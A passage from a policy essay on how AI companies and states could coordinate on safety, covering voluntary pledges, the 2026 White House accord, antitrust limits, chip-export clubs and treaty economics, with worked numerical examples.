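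Somebody still has to check that the signatories comply. Suppose the payoffs build up evenly over a year and the contract ends as soon as anyone discovers a breach. A company that cheats earns money at a rate of $1.7 billion a year until it is caught and nothing afterwards, so cheating pays only if it stays hidden for at least about ten months. Quarterly inspections would be enough to deter cheating if they reliably caught it.

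If the harm fell mostly on outsiders, no amount of inspection would help, because the developers who signed even a perfectly enforced contract would lose more than they gained. In this example, the contract is worth signing only if they would suffer more than about 42 percent of the harm.

### Pledges from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. The forum supports safety research and helps its members share information about threats and vulnerabilities. Companies can cooperate on this work fairly easily, because a company usually gives up little by warning others about a new attack. The forum doesn't set the pace of its members' AI development or fine them.

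At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks that defined intolerable levels of risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those levels. But each company chose its own levels. Four more companies joined later, and by late 2025, 12 of the 20 had published a framework.

The frameworks were often vague. Lily Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve against 65 criteria in *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), and the results ranged from 8 to 35 percent. They calculated that a company could have reached 52 percent by copying the best practices in its rivals' documents, so known methods could have fixed much of the weakness. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored companies on earlier promises, made to the White House in 2023. OpenAI scored 83 percent, but the average was a little over half, and the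 average for protecting model weights was 17 percent. The scores rely on what companies disclosed, so some may have done more than they published.

Companies have also made their promises depend on what rivals do. In February 2025, Google DeepMind said that its adoption of its own protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. That April, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to make any such change publicly, and only if the change didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

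In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop training more powerful models if it couldn't show beforehand that its safety measures were adequate. It did so partly because its rivals had not matched the pledge. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors raced ahead. The new policy kept some commitments that Anthropic would meet alone and listed stronger measures that it recommended for the whole industry.

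These clauses resemble conditional commitments, but they lack what makes an assurance contract work, because nobody else has to sign anything and each company judges for itself whether a rival has failed. If five developers each independently had a 90 percent chance of keeping a promise, there would be a 41 percent chance that at least one would break it and give the others an excuse to do the same.

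### The 2026 calls to slow down

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement argued that companies and countries might need the option to slow down and were under intense pressure not to do so alone. It did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

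John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed the statement partly because it helped establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be needed. The minimum-effort games described earlier give his reasoning some support, because a written instruction worked only when every player knew the others had received it.

Amodei's September essay turned the request into a three-step plan: evaluators inside companies, coordination among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments. Murphy's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (2026) reports support from two of Amodei's main competitors the same day. Berkowitz's *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026) counts endorsements of a slower pace from the four biggest laboratories within nine hours. But Huamani's *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) describes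 other technology leaders objecting to the idea that their companies could not ensure safety by themselves.

Supporting a slower pace is easier than agreeing on what to slow. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, separates three options:

- limits on inputs, such as the computing power a company uses for research;
- safety standards that a company must meet before it develops a model further;
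- limits on how much progress a company may make in a given time.

Mark Zuckerberg suggested that Meta might move computing power from research to serving customers. Leicht thinks limits on inputs such as computing power are popular because they are easy to measure and agree to, but he also expects companies to game them. The audited compute reports described earlier would make that harder. A limit on progress would need an agreed measure of capability, and companies would have a reason to do badly on the test.

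The clearest result so far is that Anthropic and OpenAI have both committed to the monitoring in Amodei's plan. Evaluators would have offices, access badges and company laptops, and would check training processes as well as finished models. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic had begun working with its evaluators. This monitoring could provide the inspections that an assurance contract needs, but it doesn't commit either company to a slower pace, and the evaluators have no power to impose one.

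### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the four layers of control that it asks for:

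1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended;
2. an internal team that checks these controls;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board that oversees the rest.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord created no legal duties, but Trump called it "morally binding". Basu's *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026) notes that the accord refers vaguely to future laws and that Amodei called it only "a start".

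The agreement had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

| Deadline | What each company will do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
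| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

There is no deadline for finishing an audit, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor. The companies also promised only to "aim" for the board meeting, according to White House wording quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The dates are still useful because anyone can see in January which companies have hired an auditor.

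Very little of this binds anyone in law.

| Promise | Who made it | Consequence of breaking it |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | Twenty companies | Bad publicity |
| Published safety framework | Each developer separately | A fine of up to $1 million under California's SB 53, for the largest developers |
| Embedded evaluators | Anthropic and OpenAI | Bad publicity, and perhaps a critical report |
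| White House accord | Six companies | No legal penalty, but possible pressure from the government |

The California law comes closest to making a company's promise enforceable, because it requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. But a company can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version and explains the change.

A voluntary promise to a government can also be hard to break. An executive order in June set up voluntary government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before release, according to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026). The Center for American Progress argues that the administration has since controlled releases through what amounts to licensing, without explicit authority from Congress. If so, a company that ignored the accord might worry about its next release. But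 officials could enforce the promises selectively, and the next administration could drop them.

### The windfall clause

A company could also promise in advance to donate a large share of any extreme profits to good causes. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed this commitment, called a windfall clause, in 2020, mainly to spread the gains from AI more fairly. The expected cost of signing early is relatively low because such profits are unlikely.

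Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, asked whether the clause would also make a race safer. They added it to the model by Armstrong and colleagues in which *e* measures the enmity between teams. If the winner donates a share τ of its prize, and *d* measures how bad a team considers those donations compared with a disaster, enmity falls to

e × (1 − τ) / (1 − τd).

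A team with *d* = 0 values the donations as highly as winning the whole prize, while a team with *d* = 1 considers them as bad as a disaster. The clause takes effect only if every team signs, so it is an assurance contract.

In the earlier example with five teams that knew nothing about their capabilities, the chance of disaster was 60 percent. Suppose they all pledge two thirds of the prize and *d* is 0.2. Enmity falls from 1 to 0.38, which makes losing so much less painful that every team chooses full safety. Each team's expected payoff rises from 0.08 to 0.60, where 1 is the value of winning safely and keeping everything. If the teams cared much less about the causes, with *d* at 0.8, the same pledge would reduce the chance of disaster only to 44 percent.

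A team might regret its pledge after learning that it was far ahead. Bova and colleagues find that this is rare. Under their equations, in the example where capabilities range from 0 to 2 and *d* is 0.2, a leader would want to withdraw only if its lead were above 0.87. That happens in about 6 percent of races with five teams but 32 percent of races with two, so the clause is less secure when fewer teams are at the frontier.

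The model assumes that the winner pays, but O'Keefe and colleagues worried that a company with extreme profits might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. Investors may object well before a company earns such profits. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. It removed the cap when it restructured in 2025, long before any investor had reached it.

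### Which agreements antitrust law allows

American antitrust law forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn price-fixing between competitors without asking whether it had benefits, but they usually judge joint research and technical standards by their overall effect on competition.

| Agreement between developers | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
| Sharing security flaws or safety research | Low, if they leave out prices and product plans |
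| Common safety tests | Low to moderate, depending on whether the tests shut out rivals |
| Limits on research or delays to new models | High |
| Prices or a division of customers | Almost certainly illegal |

The agreements that would do most to slow a race are therefore among the riskiest. There is good reason for this, because developers can gain from a delay even when society loses. Suppose two developers agree to delay their new models, which costs customers $5 billion and saves each developer $1 billion. If the delay prevents $10 billion of harm to the public, society gains $7 billion. If it prevents only $1 billion, society loses $2 billion, but the developers would be just as keen to sign because they save the same amount.

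Competitors have abused such agreements before. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls, and the companies settled. Safety is not a reliable defence either. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that competitive bidding would lead to dangerous buildings.

The September endorsements soon led to a lawsuit. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports the claim that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming paying subscribers. Similar public statements don't by themselves prove an agreement, because each chief executive could have decided independently to support Amodei. The case still gives companies a reason to be careful about what they discuss next.

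Amodei had acknowledged that some useful coordination was "legally challenging" and would need government support. AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson responded that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both an exemption and new regulations, Godoy (2026) reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force that meets the accord's signatories.

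Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) also opposed an exemption, but many wanted official guidance. A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge a plan. Miller likewise argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. That is probably right for testing and information sharing. But a review letter would not stop private plaintiffs like the subscribers from suing over a joint slowdown.

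A narrow antitrust exemption could let AI companies agree on a specific limit for a fixed period, with officials present at the meetings and a ban on discussing prices. The government supervised similar coordination between competitors in 2020, when it used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers work together during the pandemic with some antitrust protection. A law that set the pace of AI development for every developer would make an exemption largely unnecessary, because the companies would no longer need to agree on it.

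### Who should set the pace

*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse". In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but thinks it comes second to commercial ambition, since Anthropic was preparing to sell shares while warning of danger. Karpf also thinks that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

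Karpf is especially doubtful about embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but the government requires banks to accept those supervisors. Karpf also expects that evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees beside them will eventually apply for jobs there. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

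That comparison fits the accord better than it fits METR, which depends on the companies for access but not for money. Andersen earned $52 million from Enron in 2000, and companies will likewise hire their own auditors under the accord. The published commitments don't prevent a company from choosing a lenient auditor.

Supporters of the 2026 proposals can fairly reply that they did not ask to regulate themselves indefinitely. The employees appealed to the US government, and Amodei wants governments to make embedded evaluators compulsory and has outlined legislation on the pace of development. Voluntary steps can also start before Congress agrees on a bill, and they help regulators learn what inspectors need to see. But these points justify the promises only as preparation for a law. Until a law passes, the companies decide how much their evaluators see, and each can resume development at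 full speed when it likes.

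## Clubs that withhold benefits from outsiders

No authority can impose the same safety rules on every country, and careful states can't stop careless ones from benefiting from a lower risk of disaster. But careful states can form what economists call a club, offering something else that careless states want, such as advanced chips or access to customers, only to states that adopt the same rules.

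In 1965, the economist James Buchanan set out a theory of clubs to close what he called the "awesome Samuelson gap" between purely private and purely public goods. One of his examples was a shared swimming pool. Suppose the pool costs $100,000 a year, and each member adds crowding that costs every member $10 a year. With 50 members, each bears $2,500 a year in dues and crowding. With 100 members, each bears $2,000, and with 200, $2,500 again. The members should therefore limit the club to 100 people and exclude everyone else.

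States in an AI club would instead exclude outsiders to give them a reason to join. One state's safety doesn't leave less for the others, so members gain from every extra state that follows the rules.

### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, applied the idea to climate change. Club members would charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions and put a tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would punish non-members through trade, a separate relationship from which every country gains. If members instead punished a polluting country by polluting more themselves, the extra emissions would harm them too.

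Nordhaus simulated 15 regions that joined or left a climate club according to their own interests, with four carbon prices and tariffs from 0 to 10 percent. With no tariff, no region joined at any of the four carbon prices. Even a club that began with the countries bound by the Kyoto Protocol's targets dissolved.

| Agreed carbon price, per ton | Effect of the tariff |
|---|---|
| $12.50 or $25 | About 2 to 3 percent is enough for full participation |
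| $50 | 5 percent achieves more than 90 percent of the possible gains |
| $100 | Even 10 percent does not bring in every region |

In one example, the other rich countries have joined at a price of $25 and the United States is deciding whether to follow. Joining would leave it $8.2 billion a year worse off if the club had no tariff, but $44.1 billion better off if the club had a 4 percent tariff. Much of that gain is tariff income from the remaining outsiders, which would disappear if they joined too. But avoiding the club's tariffs would by itself save the United States $15.6 billion, almost twice the loss from joining a club without tariffs.

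The $100 target price fails because it raises the cost of membership but not its benefits. At medium tariffs, so few regions joined that the global average carbon price was lower than with a $50 target. An AI club could make the same mistake by setting standards so strict that most states would prefer to stay out.

Nordhaus assumed that outsiders would not retaliate, that governments would rewrite trade law to allow the tariffs, and that small tariffs would benefit the countries that imposed them. His model also has no catastrophic threshold, so it is a better guide to the incentives for joining an AI club than to how much safety the club would produce.

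### When a state would join

A state has a reason to join when

A > C − S.

Here *A* is the value of the access the club offers, *C* is the cost of complying with its rules, and *S* is the extra safety the state gets from its own compliance. The formula leaves out the safety that other members supply, because the state receives it whether or not it joins.

Suppose three states are considering a strict safety standard. The large state receives 25 percent of the benefit from any harm prevented, the middle-sized state 4 percent and the small state 0.1 percent.

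| | Large state | Middle-sized state | Small state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of complying (C) | $40 billion | $5 billion | $100 million |
| Harm prevented worldwide | $80 billion | $10 billion | $200 million |
| Its own share of that benefit (S) | $20 billion | $400 million | $200,000 |
| Access must be worth more than | $20 billion | $4.6 billion | $99.8 million |
| Value of access (A) | $15 billion | $12 billion | $500 million |
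| Does it join? | No | Yes | Yes |

Without the offer of access to the club's chips and models, none of the three would comply. The small state gains almost nothing from its own caution, so its decision depends almost entirely on access. The large state gains extra safety worth half its costs, but it needs access less because it makes many of its own chips and models.

A milder standard might bring the large state in. If complying cost that state $20 billion and prevented $60 billion of harm, *S* would be $15 billion, and access would need to be worth only $5 billion. The large state would join, and its compliance would prevent $60 billion of harm instead of none.

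States also have to believe that the club will carry out its threat. If a state thinks the members will exclude it with probability *p*, the condition becomes *p*A > C − S. The middle-sized state should then comply only if it thinks exclusion is more than 38 percent likely.

### What an AI club could withhold

| Benefit | Can members withhold it? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Yes, while they control the supply chain | Outsiders have more reason to make their own |
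| Cloud access | Yes, and at short notice | Outsiders may rent through front companies |
| Market access | Yes, for products that customs officers can identify | Members' consumers pay more |
| Access to models | Only partly, because people can copy open-weight or stolen models | Outsiders may turn to less careful suppliers |
| Threat information | Yes | Attacks on outsiders can spread to members |
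| Safety tools | Yes, until someone publishes them | Outsiders' models stay more dangerous |

Chips are the benefit that gives a club the most leverage over outsiders. O'Keefe (2024) wrote in *Chips for Peace* that the United States and its democratic allies contributed more than 90 percent of the value of the chip supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC made 90 percent of advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the lithography machines needed to produce them. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts American AI computing power at about nine times China's.

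Chips keep working after a club expels their owner, so a state could stockpile them, break the rules and run its existing data centres for years. A cloud company can cut off a customer the same day, so a club that rented out computing power would keep more leverage over its members than one that shipped them chips.

### Certifying states

The most detailed design comes from Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They propose an International AI Organization that would certify states and leave the regulation of companies to national governments. It would work as follows:

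1. States agree on minimum safety standards for civilian AI.
2. Each state requires licences for powerful models, the companies that train them and large data centres, such as those with more than 1,000 advanced chips.
3. The organization checks whether the state has passed these laws and can enforce them, and certifies it if so.
4. Certified states ban imports of products whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified states.
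5. They may also refuse to export chips and other AI inputs to uncertified states.

National regulators would inspect companies in their own countries, so frontier developers would not have to show their methods to officials from rival countries. A state too small to run its own regulator could ask the organization to inspect its companies.

In a stronger version, a state would have to write the trade restrictions into its own law before it could be certified. This is a clever answer to second-order free riding, because the punishment would happen automatically unless a government acted to stop it. But Trager and colleagues think that if one of the largest markets left, others might follow.

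Aviation already works in a similar way. A United Nations agency audits how well each state oversees its airlines, and the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from American airports if that oversight falls short. Governments also use a blacklist to pressure countries with weak laws against money laundering. Between 2012 and 2022, the share of countries complying with the international recommendations rose from 36 to 76 percent. It is much harder to tell how far money laundering fell, and an AI club could have the same trouble if states passed good laws and enforced them badly.

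### Chips for Peace

O'Keefe's design relies more on chips and offers poorer countries more in return. Its members would make three commitments:

- to regulate frontier AI within their borders so as to prevent catastrophes;
- to share the benefits of safe AI, especially with countries that would otherwise miss out;
- to stop non-members from undermining the first two commitments, mainly through controls on chips and cloud computing.

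An international body would set the standards, and its experts and other member states would check compliance. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of frontier hardware and software.

Benefit-sharing, which could include cash, cheap access to models or computing capacity, makes membership worth more to states with little AI industry to protect. In the example above, a $50 million grant would halve the minimum that access had to be worth to the small state. But O'Keefe warns that a recipient might take the benefits and then leave, which is another reason to lend computing time instead of giving away chips.

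The plan works best if private companies do most frontier development and governments regulate them in good faith. A government that sees its leading developer as a military asset may be lenient with it, and other club members might hesitate to expel that country if they depend on its chips.

### Coalitions of middle powers

Clubs led by the United States do little to restrain the United States. As an alternative, *How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Alex Amadori and colleagues, 2025) proposes that middle powers use trade restrictions to press even the superpowers to stop developing superintelligence.

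Several middle powers control parts of the supply chain that the superpowers need. The Netherlands has ASML, South Korea has Samsung, and Japan, Germany and Britain supply other important inputs or intellectual property. But these countries also depend on the United States. ASML makes the light sources for its most advanced machines in California, and many of these countries rely on American troops for their defence. A threat to cut off the United States would therefore have a low *p*.

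A more modest coalition could pay for remedies that its members would not fund separately. Suppose ten countries each contribute $100 million to a shared testing programme. Each dollar prevents $5 of harm worldwide, and each country receives 3 percent of that benefit. Their combined $1 billion prevents $5 billion of harm, so each country gains $150 million, which is $50 million more than it contributed.

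Each country would gain $85 million by leaving, since it would save $100 million and lose only $15 million of protection. To prevent this, the members would have to offer something worth more than $85 million to each country, such as time on a shared computing cluster, and withhold it from countries that left. Nordhaus found the same problem in climate coalitions, where groups of identical countries without penalties were stable only with two or three members.

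### What today's chip coalitions require

Governments already use chips as leverage, but mostly for security and trade. The Biden administration's diffusion rule of January 2025 sorted countries into tiers and offered those in the middle tier more chips if their data centres met American security standards. The Trump administration dropped the rule that May. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) favoured keeping some version of the tiers and using chips to make deals with "geopolitical swing states". CNAS (2025), a security think tank, recommended that chip partnerships with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia include safeguards to stop either country from overtaking the United States in computing power.

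Conditions like these can make chips harder to steal or divert, but they don't require a state to test the models that developers train on those chips.

Pax Silica, the largest current coalition, asks for even less. The United States and six other countries launched it in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain. By August 2026 its declaration had 25 signatories, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), and 35 countries had signed a separate statement on AI opportunity. The European Union joined in June 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026).

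The *Pax Silica Declaration* calls "trustworthy systems" essential but sets no safety standard, and the Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* describes it as a non-binding statement of intent. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* says Pax Silica focuses less on restricting access to frontier AI than Biden's policies did, and more on making deals. New India Abroad reported that Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge, said "We believe in AI opportunity, not AI trepidation". He added that the United States would resist other countries' attempts to apply "censorship and burdensome regulations" beyond their borders.

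Pax Silica could still be useful to a future safety club because it includes many of the countries such a club would need. But adding a safety condition would be difficult while the American government uses the initiative to promote what Helberg called a "pro-innovation, pro-adoption approach to AI policy".

### The Montreal Protocol

The best precedent for a safety club is the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The treaty required members to ban imports of these chemicals from non-members. Later it also required them to ban exports of the chemicals to non-members, and imports of non-members' products that contained CFCs, such as refrigerators and aerosol cans. South Korea, whose exporters faced these restrictions, joined in 1992. By 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined.

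Several features made the threat credible:

- The treaty took effect only once it had at least 11 members that together accounted for two thirds of world consumption, so outsiders faced the loss of a large market from the start.
- The restrictions were part of the treaty, so members did not have to agree on a new punishment each time.
- Enforcement cost members little, because they could make the chemicals themselves and increasingly had substitutes. Import bans also protected their own manufacturers from competitors who ignored the rules.
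- Customs officers could identify a shipment of CFCs or a refrigerator that contained them.

The treaty also gave developing countries more time to comply, and from 1991 a fund helped to pay their costs. Large developing countries had objected to the original terms, and China and India joined only after members had agreed to create the fund. The fund's effect is hard to separate from that of the trade restrictions, but together they raised *A* and lowered *C*.

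The US government estimated that the treaty's benefits to Americans would be more than a hundred times its cost. In the joining condition, *S* was far larger than *C*, so the United States had a reason to comply even without any access. Trager and colleagues add that American companies probably supported the treaty partly because they wanted foreign competitors to face the same rules.

No comparable estimate exists for AI, and governments disagree about the danger. AI products are also harder to check at the border. The ozone negotiators considered restricting goods made with CFCs but no longer containing them, such as some electronics, and decided in 1993 that this was impractical. A car designed with the help of an uncertified AI model poses the same problem. This is a serious objection to a broad import ban like the one Trager and colleagues propose. A club would do better to restrict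 chips, cloud services and direct access to models, which officials can identify more easily.

### Sharing safety tools with outsiders

A club that withheld the best safety tests and monitoring methods from outsiders would make its own members less safe, because one careless developer can endanger everyone. It can give those tools to everyone and withhold access to chips and markets instead.

Blomquist and colleagues warn that some safety work also makes models more capable. Members could share that work only with states able to protect it, and publish the rest. Publishing would give up a little leverage over outsiders, but a threat to keep a neighbour's AI unsafe is not very convincing anyway.

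### A rival club

Chips give a club much less leverage if outsiders can get them elsewhere. China is building its own chip industry, and O'Keefe accepts that its success would seriously weaken his plan unless the club admitted China.

In the earlier example, the middle-sized state would gain $7.4 billion from joining the club, after subtracting its costs and adding the value of the extra safety. Suppose a rival offers the state less advanced chips worth $8 billion, with no safety conditions, and the state can accept only one offer. It will choose the rival's, even though the first club's chips are worth 50% more. The first club could compete by helping with the state's compliance costs, but lowering its safety standards to outbid the rival would defeat the club's purpose.

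For now, the computing gap that Parrack describes limits how much China can offer. The gap would be most useful for bringing China into an agreement while it still needs foreign chips. The two clubs could also remain separate but recognise the same minimum safety rules, so that no state could escape the rules by switching clubs.

The United States has made its threat to withhold chips less believable. Kyiv Post's *State Dept. Defends China Chip Exports, Unveils Pax Silica Supply-Chain Initiative* reports that Helberg defended approving some exports of Nvidia's AI chips to China. There may be good commercial reasons for those sales, but a government that approves them without asking for safety rules in return can't use those chips as leverage to get such rules.

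### The cost to members

Nordhaus's tariffs bring revenue to the countries that levy them, while an export ban reduces sales. Suppose a chip maker sells $20 billion of chips a year to outsiders, and half of that revenue is profit. If members would buy $15 billion of those chips during a shortage, a ban would cost the company $2.5 billion in profit. If they would buy only $2 billion when chips are plentiful, it would cost $9 billion. The company therefore loses least from a ban during a shortage, and will lobby hardest against it when the shortage ends.

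The Carnegie Endowment warned that excessive controls would cut American companies off from major foreign markets and could endanger the country's lead. Members could limit these losses by restricting only the most advanced chips. They could also share the losses, so that chip-making countries did not bear them alone while every member was protected.

Each exporter would still be tempted to take the sales that another had refused. Existing export-control groups for weapons and dangerous chemicals address this with a "no undercut" policy, under which members agree not to supply a buyer that another member has turned down. An AI club would need the same rule and good information about who was buying.

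### Trade law and legitimacy

World Trade Organization (WTO) rules generally forbid members from discriminating between one another's goods. Nordhaus thought a tariff on all imports from outsiders conflicted with these rules and proposed amending them.

Restrictions limited to AI have a better chance of surviving a WTO challenge. Trager and colleagues point to exceptions for protecting life and health and for essential security interests. A WTO panel would probably ask how important the goal was, how much the measure contributed to it, how far it restricted trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative was reasonably available. On these grounds, a ban on selling advanced chips to states that don't inspect their data centres would be easier to defend than a tariff on unrelated goods from those states, such as shoes.

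The Montreal Protocol also let non-member states escape its trade restrictions by showing that they complied with the treaty's limits. An AI club with a similar exemption could argue that it was penalising dangerous conduct and not a country's choice of allies. Even with a strong legal case, the club could face retaliation, and a large state could do it considerable damage by withholding minerals or closing its market.

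Excluded states may see the club as a way for rich countries to protect their lead. Trager and colleagues accept that a club could start faster than a global body but would have less legitimacy, which could make outsiders less willing to follow its standards. They suggest starting with a small group that intends to expand, and giving seats on the governing board to states without frontier developers. O'Keefe would let recipient countries take the lead in deciding which benefits they need.

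A safety club should avoid inconsistent membership. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* notes that Pax Silica has been criticized for this because it leaves out Canada and Mexico. A safety club would need published entry standards and a right to appeal against rejection. If members disliked a state's government and rejected it even though it met the standards, other outsiders would have less reason to comply, since complying might not get them in.

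## Treaties, international bodies and shared laboratories

Nobody can force a state to sign a treaty or stay in one. Unless a club threatens to withhold chips or trade, an agreement therefore lasts only if every member prefers keeping it to leaving. In *A Theory of International Cooperation*, Barrett (1998) found discouraging limits on how much cooperation such self-enforcing agreements can achieve.

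### Why three states sign and seven stay out

Suppose ten states can each contribute to a shared safety programme. Contributing costs a state $2.5 billion and gives each of the ten, including the contributor, $1 billion of protection. A state that contributes alone loses $1.5 billion, but if all ten contribute, each gains $7.5 billion.

In Barrett's model, states first choose whether to sign a treaty. The signatories then decide together whether to contribute. The other states decide separately, and none of them contributes.

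| Signatories | Net gain to each signatory | Gain to each outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Two | $0, because they don't contribute | $0 |
| Three | $0.5 billion | $3 billion |
| Four | $1.5 billion | $4 billion |
| Ten | $7.5 billion | No outsiders |

If only two states sign, each would lose $0.5 billion by contributing, so neither does. If three sign, each gains $0.5 billion by contributing, and none wants to leave because the other two would then stop contributing and it would lose that gain. A fourth state would gain $1.5 billion by signing but already gets $3 billion by staying out, so the treaty stops at three members. Together, the ten states gain $22.5 billion out of a possible $75 billion.

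All ten could instead sign and threaten to stop contributing if anyone left. But if one state left, the other nine would still gain $6.5 billion each by continuing and nothing by stopping, so they would continue, and the leaver would get $9 billion instead of $7.5 billion. The threat is believable only when the remaining members would lose money by continuing. If a contribution costs *c* and gives each state *d*, the stable number of signatories is therefore the smallest whole number greater than *c*/*d*.

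More expensive contributions bring in more signatories, but they also leave less to gain.

| Cost of a contribution | States that sign | Total gain from the treaty | Total gain if all ten contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 billion | 2 | $17 billion | $85 billion |
| $2.5 billion | 3 | $22.5 billion | $75 billion |
| $5.5 billion | 6 | $27 billion | $45 billion |
| $9.5 billion | 10 | $5 billion | $5 billion |

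Barrett also finds that getting states to join a treaty is harder than getting members to comply. The worst a member can do by cheating is to act as it would after leaving, so a threat that deters it from leaving also deters it from cheating. This argument assumes that everyone can see who has contributed, which is far from true of AI research.

The model uses identical states and simple payoffs. Karp and Simon (2012), in *Participation Games and International Environmental Agreements*, point out that economists' belief that coalitions would be small rested on particular mathematical examples, so three is not a universal limit. Real treaties are often much larger. Nearly every country has joined the Paris climate agreement, but each chooses its own target, so membership can require very little. A large AI treaty might likewise require little more of its members than they would do anyway.

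### Minimum participation and side payments

Many treaties take effect only after a certain number of states have joined. In the example, a minimum of three would protect the first state to sign from contributing alone. A minimum of ten would let any one state block the treaty by refusing, but this would deter free riding only if the others kept to the minimum. If nine had signed, they would want to lower it and go ahead, as four developers in an earlier example would have gone ahead without the fifth. Barrett notes that most treaties end up with more members than their minimum, which suggests that these clauses mainly help states coordinate and do little to deter free riding.

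A high minimum for ratification that states can't easily change can instead keep a treaty from taking effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 needs 44 named states to ratify it. Several, including the United States and China, never have, so thirty years later the treaty is still not in force.

The three signatories could also offer outsiders side payments to contribute. Contributing leaves an outsider $1.5 billion worse off but brings the signatories a total of $3 billion, so they could cover its loss and keep the rest. If they paid all seven outsiders, each signatory would end up with $4 billion and each paid state with $9 billion. Every signatory would then prefer to be a paid state, so the arrangement could collapse.

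Side payments are more stable when one state gains far more than the others. A state that valued each contribution at $3 billion would contribute without any treaty, and it would gain another $1.5 billion for every other state it paid to contribute. Barrett describes rich countries as in a similar position on ozone, where the difficulty was making a ban attractive to poorer countries. On AI, the United States is the most likely payer if Jones's estimates of what safety is worth to Americans are roughly right.

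### What international bodies cost

States fund international bodies through voluntary contributions or through assessed ones, which are compulsory shares set by a formula. The United Nations (UN) assesses the United States at 22 percent of its regular budget and China at about 20 percent. On that scale, an AI agency costing $500 million a year would charge the United States about $110 million, China about $100 million, and its poorest members $5,000 each. A formula makes free riding harder, but a government can still pay late or withdraw. In January 2026 the United States announced that it would leave dozens of international bodies, including the UN's climate panel.

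| Body | Approximate budget | Who sets each share | Power over states |
|---|---|---|---|
| CERN, the particle-physics laboratory | 1.2 billion Swiss francs a year from members | A formula based on national income | None over research elsewhere |
| International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | A little over €400 million a year, plus voluntary gifts | A formula close to the UN's | Inspects nuclear sites and reports breaches |
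| Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change | 10 million Swiss francs a year | Each donor | None |
| Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria | $11 billion, pledged in 2025 for three years | Each donor | Can stop its grants |

At the rate Goldman Sachs forecasts, the AI industry would spend as much as the IAEA's regular budget in about three hours. Money is therefore a small obstacle to creating an AI inspectorate, and persuading states to let the inspectors in is a much larger one.

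### A shared laboratory

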